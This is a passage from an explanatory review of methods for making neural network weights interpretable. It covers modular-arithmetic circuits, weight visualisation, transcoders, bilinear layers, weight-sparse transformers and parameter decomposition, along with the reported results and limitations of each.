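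The transform works because addition modulo 113 goes round in a circle, as waves do. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that it is specific to this task. Even multiplication modulo a prime needs a different approach. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that an earlier study of transformers trained on multiplication found every frequency in use and no clear pattern. Another study derived suitable weights mathematically and found that they contained discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Sorting the columns by their logarithms before applying the transform is therefore worth trying, but only for someone who already knows that the network multiplies.

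## Making the weights of larger models readable

The Fourier transform made the addition network readable, but nobody knows of a similar shortcut for most of what a language model does. Researchers have therefore looked for more general methods. Some work on a model that has already been trained, while others require building or training the model differently.

### Names for hidden rows and columns

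People had often drawn the first-layer weights of image classifiers, but Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) point out in *Visualizing Weights* that hardly anyone had looked at the weights between hidden layers. They labelled the hidden units of one classifier, InceptionV1, with pictures made by feature visualisation, which generates an image that strongly excites a given unit.

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which applies the same small grid of weights at every position in an image. The weights from one hidden unit to another can therefore be drawn as a grid. When the grid appears beside pictures of what each unit responds to, a reader can often tell what the weights do. For example, the weights into a unit that detects cars make it respond more strongly to windows in the upper part of the grid and wheels in the lower part.

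Voss and colleagues also multiplied the weights of neighbouring layers, ignoring the activation functions in between, which amounts to adding up path products. This showed that one unit responds to an absence of colour in the centre of its patch. But the method fails for a unit that detects boundaries. That unit responds whether fine texture is on one side of the boundary or the other, but through different intermediate units. The two sets of path products cancel, so the unit appears to have no connection to fine texture.

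The final picture is still a diagram of weights, and labeling it takes little effort because software generates the labels. But someone still has to choose which weights to draw. Voss and colleagues usually drew the largest, and say they don't know how much the many small ones contribute. It is also hard to represent a unit that responds to several unrelated things in a single picture. The article reports no ablations or other interventions, so its readings are less well tested than those of the 1986 XOR network.

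### Weights between learned features

Many hidden units in a language model have no simple description because of superposition. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) replaces a block of hidden units with a transcoder, which is a layer of features. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what it reads from the residual stream, and a decoder vector, which determines what it writes back. Training pushes the transcoder to reproduce the original block's output and penalizes the features' activity, so most features should be off at any time.

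The contribution of an earlier feature, i, to a later one, j, is then

a_i × (d_i · e_j)

where a_i is the activity of feature i, d_i is its decoder vector and e_j is the encoder vector of feature j. As *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) explains, only a_i depends on the input. The product in brackets is a fixed weight. If d_i is (1, 2) and e_j is (3, −1), the weight is 3 − 2 = 1, and an activity of 4 contributes 4. Rotating the residual stream changes both vectors but not the weight.

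One could draw these weights as a Hinton diagram with a named feature for every row and column. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) argues that such connections carry over between inputs. If one feature was the main cause of another's activation on one input, it will probably activate that feature on other inputs too, unless other features counteract it. An ordinary block of hidden units has no such fixed connections, because an activation function comes between its input and output.

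The features may be less novel than they look. In October 2026, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* argued that many of them are "neurons in disguise", meaning they correspond to the model's own hidden units. For those features, a diagram of the original weights should show much the same structure without training a transcoder. The paper also discusses features that don't correspond to any single unit.

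Even with good features, the grid contains interference weights. In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic traced circuits in production models, using transcoders whose features can write to several layers. According to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the fixed weights between these features were so noisy that getting a clean circuit required a separate calculation for each prompt. The resulting "attribution graph" therefore shows contributions on one prompt rather than the fixed weights. The method also didn't fully explain which positions attention heads attend to.

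### Layers that multiply

Another approach is to remove the activation function. In a bilinear layer, each hidden unit calculates two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them together. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) writes the layer as

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

where ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. If hidden unit k has weights w_k and v_k and an outgoing weight p_k, the output is

Σ_k p_k (w_k · x)(v_k · x) = xᵀBx

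The matrix B has an entry for each pair of inputs. One can make it symmetric without changing the output, because x₁x₂ is the same as x₂x₁, and then split it into eigenvectors. These are directions at right angles to each other, each with a number called its eigenvalue. If e_i is an eigenvector of length 1 and λ_i its eigenvalue, the output becomes

Σ_i λ_i (e_i · x)²

XOR shows why this is useful. Here are two bilinear networks that compute it:

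| | First sum | Second sum | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| network 1, unit 1 | x₁ − x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | 1 |
| network 2, unit 1 | x₁ | x₁ − 2x₂ | 1 |
| network 2, unit 2 | x₂ | x₂ | 1 |

Both give (x₁ − x₂)², which is XOR when the inputs are 0 or 1. Their Hinton diagrams look unrelated, but they have the same matrix B, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Its only nonzero eigenvalue is 2, with eigenvector (0.71, −0.71). A Hinton diagram of this eigenvector has one white square and one black square of equal size, which a reader can recognise as a comparison of the two inputs. Reversing both colours doesn't change the output, because the result is squared.

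In a classifier for 28 × 28-pixel digits, B would have 784 × 784 = 614,656 entries for each digit. But each eigenvector has only 784 numbers, one per pixel, so you can print it as an image, much like ml4a's blurry 0. If a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, a few images describe most of what the output unit responds to. Unlike in ml4a's image, ink on the white parts alone has the same effect as an equal match with the black parts alone. Ink on both cancels out.

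Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) report in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* that a few eigenvectors capture much of the structure in toy tasks, image classification and language modelling, and that bilinear layers perform competitively. The earlier *Weight-based Decomposition* found that weight decay and noise during training made the eigenvectors easier to interpret.

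The result is still a diagram of weights, and calculating it requires no data. One could test an interpretation by setting all but the largest eigenvalues to zero and checking whether the outputs stay about the same. The main drawback is that the method requires a model with bilinear layers. Also, in the later layers of a transformer, the entries of an eigenvector correspond to coordinates of the residual stream, so another method is needed to identify what they represent.

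### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and other OpenAI researchers trained models to have few nonzero weights. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, gradually reducing the fraction kept to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. In a Hinton diagram, each hidden unit's row then has only a few squares.

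In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a person can understand a single weight, which would be one square in a Hinton diagram. They removed the weight and recorded where in a body of text the predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short Python function that describes when the weight matters.

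To test the rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, then removed it only where the rule applied. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss from 2.30 to 2.40. If restoring it only where the rule applies gives 2.31, that recovers 90 per cent of the effect. If restoring it only in the other places gives 2.38, that recovers 20 per cent. The rule's score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. To pass, a rule had to score at least 0.75 and apply to no more than half of the text.

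They repeated the test on ten fresh samples of text and counted only rules that passed reliably:

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model of Python code | 15.0% |
| a sparse model of simple stories | 9.6% |
| a dense model of the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

(The abstract's range of 12 to 31 per cent doesn't match any of the sets of rates in the results.) Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the surviving weights in even the best model have no reliable rule. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, without explaining what it does, and they can refer only to nearby words. A weight with a more abstract role would fail the test even if a person could understand it.

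Where the rules work, they provide the labels a reader of Hinton diagrams would want. One hidden unit in the OpenAI model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero incoming weights. Each weight has its own rule. Some rules cover one-digit numbers, for instance, and others cover two- or three-digit numbers. In a Hinton diagram, the unit's row would contain nine squares, each labeled with its rule.

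The OpenAI researchers studied circuits rather than single weights. They used 20 tasks in which a model has to choose between two ways of continuing some Python code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units and connections that could do it when every other unit's activation was fixed at its mean. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model with the same overall loss.

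The circuit that decides whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark has only nine connections. Early in the network, one signal is positive for either kind of opening quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and the second to copy its type. The published figure shows the weights with lines and numbers instead of the squares of a Hinton diagram. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections in all, few enough that someone might work out the mechanism from the weights alone.

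Removing the circuits severely damaged performance on the tasks. Reading another circuit led to a prediction about the model's mistakes. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far. If each open bracket counts as 1, two of them in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one and close it with too few brackets. It did, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

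Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. The researchers don't expect them to match the best models, and had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Drori, who trained the sparse story model in the table, has warned that circuits found in sparse models may be "interpretable yet unfaithful".

To learn about existing models, the OpenAI researchers also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quote type and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other quotation mark. This is encouraging, but they tried only two such cases and call the results preliminary.

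### Splitting trained weights into parts

By September 2026, researchers had also split single matrices from ordinary models with 8 billion and 27 billion parameters into simpler parts, along with nearly all the matrices in a few much smaller models. A part usually uses a list of reading weights to calculate one weighted sum of the inputs, and a list of writing weights to set how much of that sum to add to each output.

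There are many ways to split the same matrix. Take this one:

| | input 1 | input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| output 1 | 3 | 1 |
| output 2 | 1 | 3 |

One way to split the matrix is into a part for each column. Another is to have one part that reads x₁ + x₂ and adds twice that to both outputs, and a second that reads x₁ − x₂, adds it to output 1 and subtracts it from output 2. Both splits reproduce the matrix exactly. But if the inputs are always (1, 1) or (1, −1), the first split needs both parts for each input, while the second needs only one. You can't see this in the four white squares, because it depends on the data.

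Parameter decomposition tries to split a network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights, with as few parts as possible needed on any one input. In Braun and colleagues' attribution-based version (2025), each part was as large as the whole network, so the method took a lot of computation. Bushnaq and colleagues' stochastic version, from the same year, used parts like those above and tested which ones mattered by weakening them at random. Both methods were applied mainly to toy models.

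*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Its version, VPD, trains a second network to predict how much each part matters to the model's output at each token. VPD then weakens the parts predicted to matter little, both at random and in the combination an optimiser finds most damaging. If the output changes, training adjusts the parts and the predictions.

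About 10,000 parts were in use across the model's 24 main matrices, and an average of 205 were needed per token. One part in an attention layer, for example, responds to the word "it". The original model's loss was 2.71, compared with 2.72 with all the parts in place. Keeping only the parts needed at each token raised the loss to 2.94, which the original model had reached after 12 per cent of its training.

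The damaging combinations expose explanations that are too simple. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Keeping only six parts raises this to 0.895, but those six aren't a full explanation, because the probability fell below 0.0005 when an optimiser chose how much of each other part to leave in. A version of the circuit trained to withstand this had 150 parts, and Bushnaq and colleagues didn't try to understand it in full.

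They also intervened on the original model. Removing two parts lowered the probability of a correct closing angle bracket from 0.547 to 0.046, and the model predicted other closing marks instead. They then rewrote the writing weights of a part that responds to the start of an emoticon, which made the model complete emoticons as surprised faces. However, conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did this with fewer side effects. They had also chosen the task because it seemed to involve only a few parts.

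VPD has trouble with stronger tests of the same kind. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, the model's predictions had moved moderately from the original ones (a KL divergence of 0.83). After 320 steps, the divergence was 40.2. Another limitation is that the final picture is a graph of influences on one prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that one can't calculate the model's output from it, whereas a complete Hinton diagram with its numbers would be enough to run the network.

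### Parts of billion-parameter models

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tie each part of a weight matrix to a learned feature, so that the part is active only when the feature is. Their method, ASPD, trains the parts to reproduce the matrix's output, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through all the later layers. They compared ASPD with VPD and a transcoder on one matrix from each of three models.

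In one test, a language model saw four pieces of text on which a part was active and one from a different part, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would give a score of 0.2. In another, they removed the parts that most affected a chosen feature and measured how specific the damage was, compared with removing random parts:

| | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| odd one out, GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
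| odd one out, Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| odd one out, Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| specificity, GPT-2 small | 3.1 times random | 3.0 times | 0.9 times |
| specificity, Gemma-2-2B | 2.7 times random | 4.3 times | 0.5 times |
| specificity, Qwen-3-8B | 6.7 times random | 2.5 times | 0.9 times |

VPD does no better than chance on the two larger models. Bushnaq and colleagues had applied it to a whole small model at once, so it may need different settings here. ASPD also gets its results partly by dropping VPD's requirements that the parts add up to the original weights and that the output be preserved when unneeded parts are removed in any combination.

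Cao and colleagues also split all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 parts and traced how the model picks the right name in a sentence that repeats one of two names. Removing one pair of parts from an attention head suppressed the pattern of attention that the task depends on. They again draw a graph, with parts as nodes and arrows based on how well one part's writing weights match another's reading weights.

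*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method whose output looks most like a Hinton diagram. The method replaces a matrix with the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. For example, if each of four inputs connects to each of four outputs with a weight of 1, the diagram has 16 squares. If one intermediate unit instead adds up the inputs and passes the total to every output, only eight squares are needed.

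This is cheap. For one matrix of GPT-2 small, the method needed a few thousand tokens of text to get close to the original model's loss, while the alternatives needed about a million. Its largest test was on one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B. Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 main matrices of GPT-2 small, leaving 26.8 million nonzero weights:

| | Loss | Tokens of text used |
|---|---|---|
| after splitting the matrices | 3.90 | 4.2 million |
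| after also retraining the nonzero weights | 3.44 | 20.6 million |
| sparse model trained from scratch | 3.45 | 2.9 billion |

They tested circuits by fixing the chosen intermediate units at their means, and then fixing all the others instead. In the single-matrix tests, their circuits needed fewer connections to preserve task performance than those from transcoders or a modified VPD. Circuits from an exact split of the same matrix into dense parts also needed more connections than theirs, so the advantage comes from the zeros and not just from the splitting.

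A circuit with fewer connections isn't necessarily readable, though. In a circuit for comparing numbers, Yan and colleagues found that four of six highly ranked units responded to numbers, quantities or measurements. This is promising, but six units is a very small sample. One of the two mostly empty grids also still uses the arbitrary coordinates of the residual stream, so rotating the stream would generally fill it with squares.
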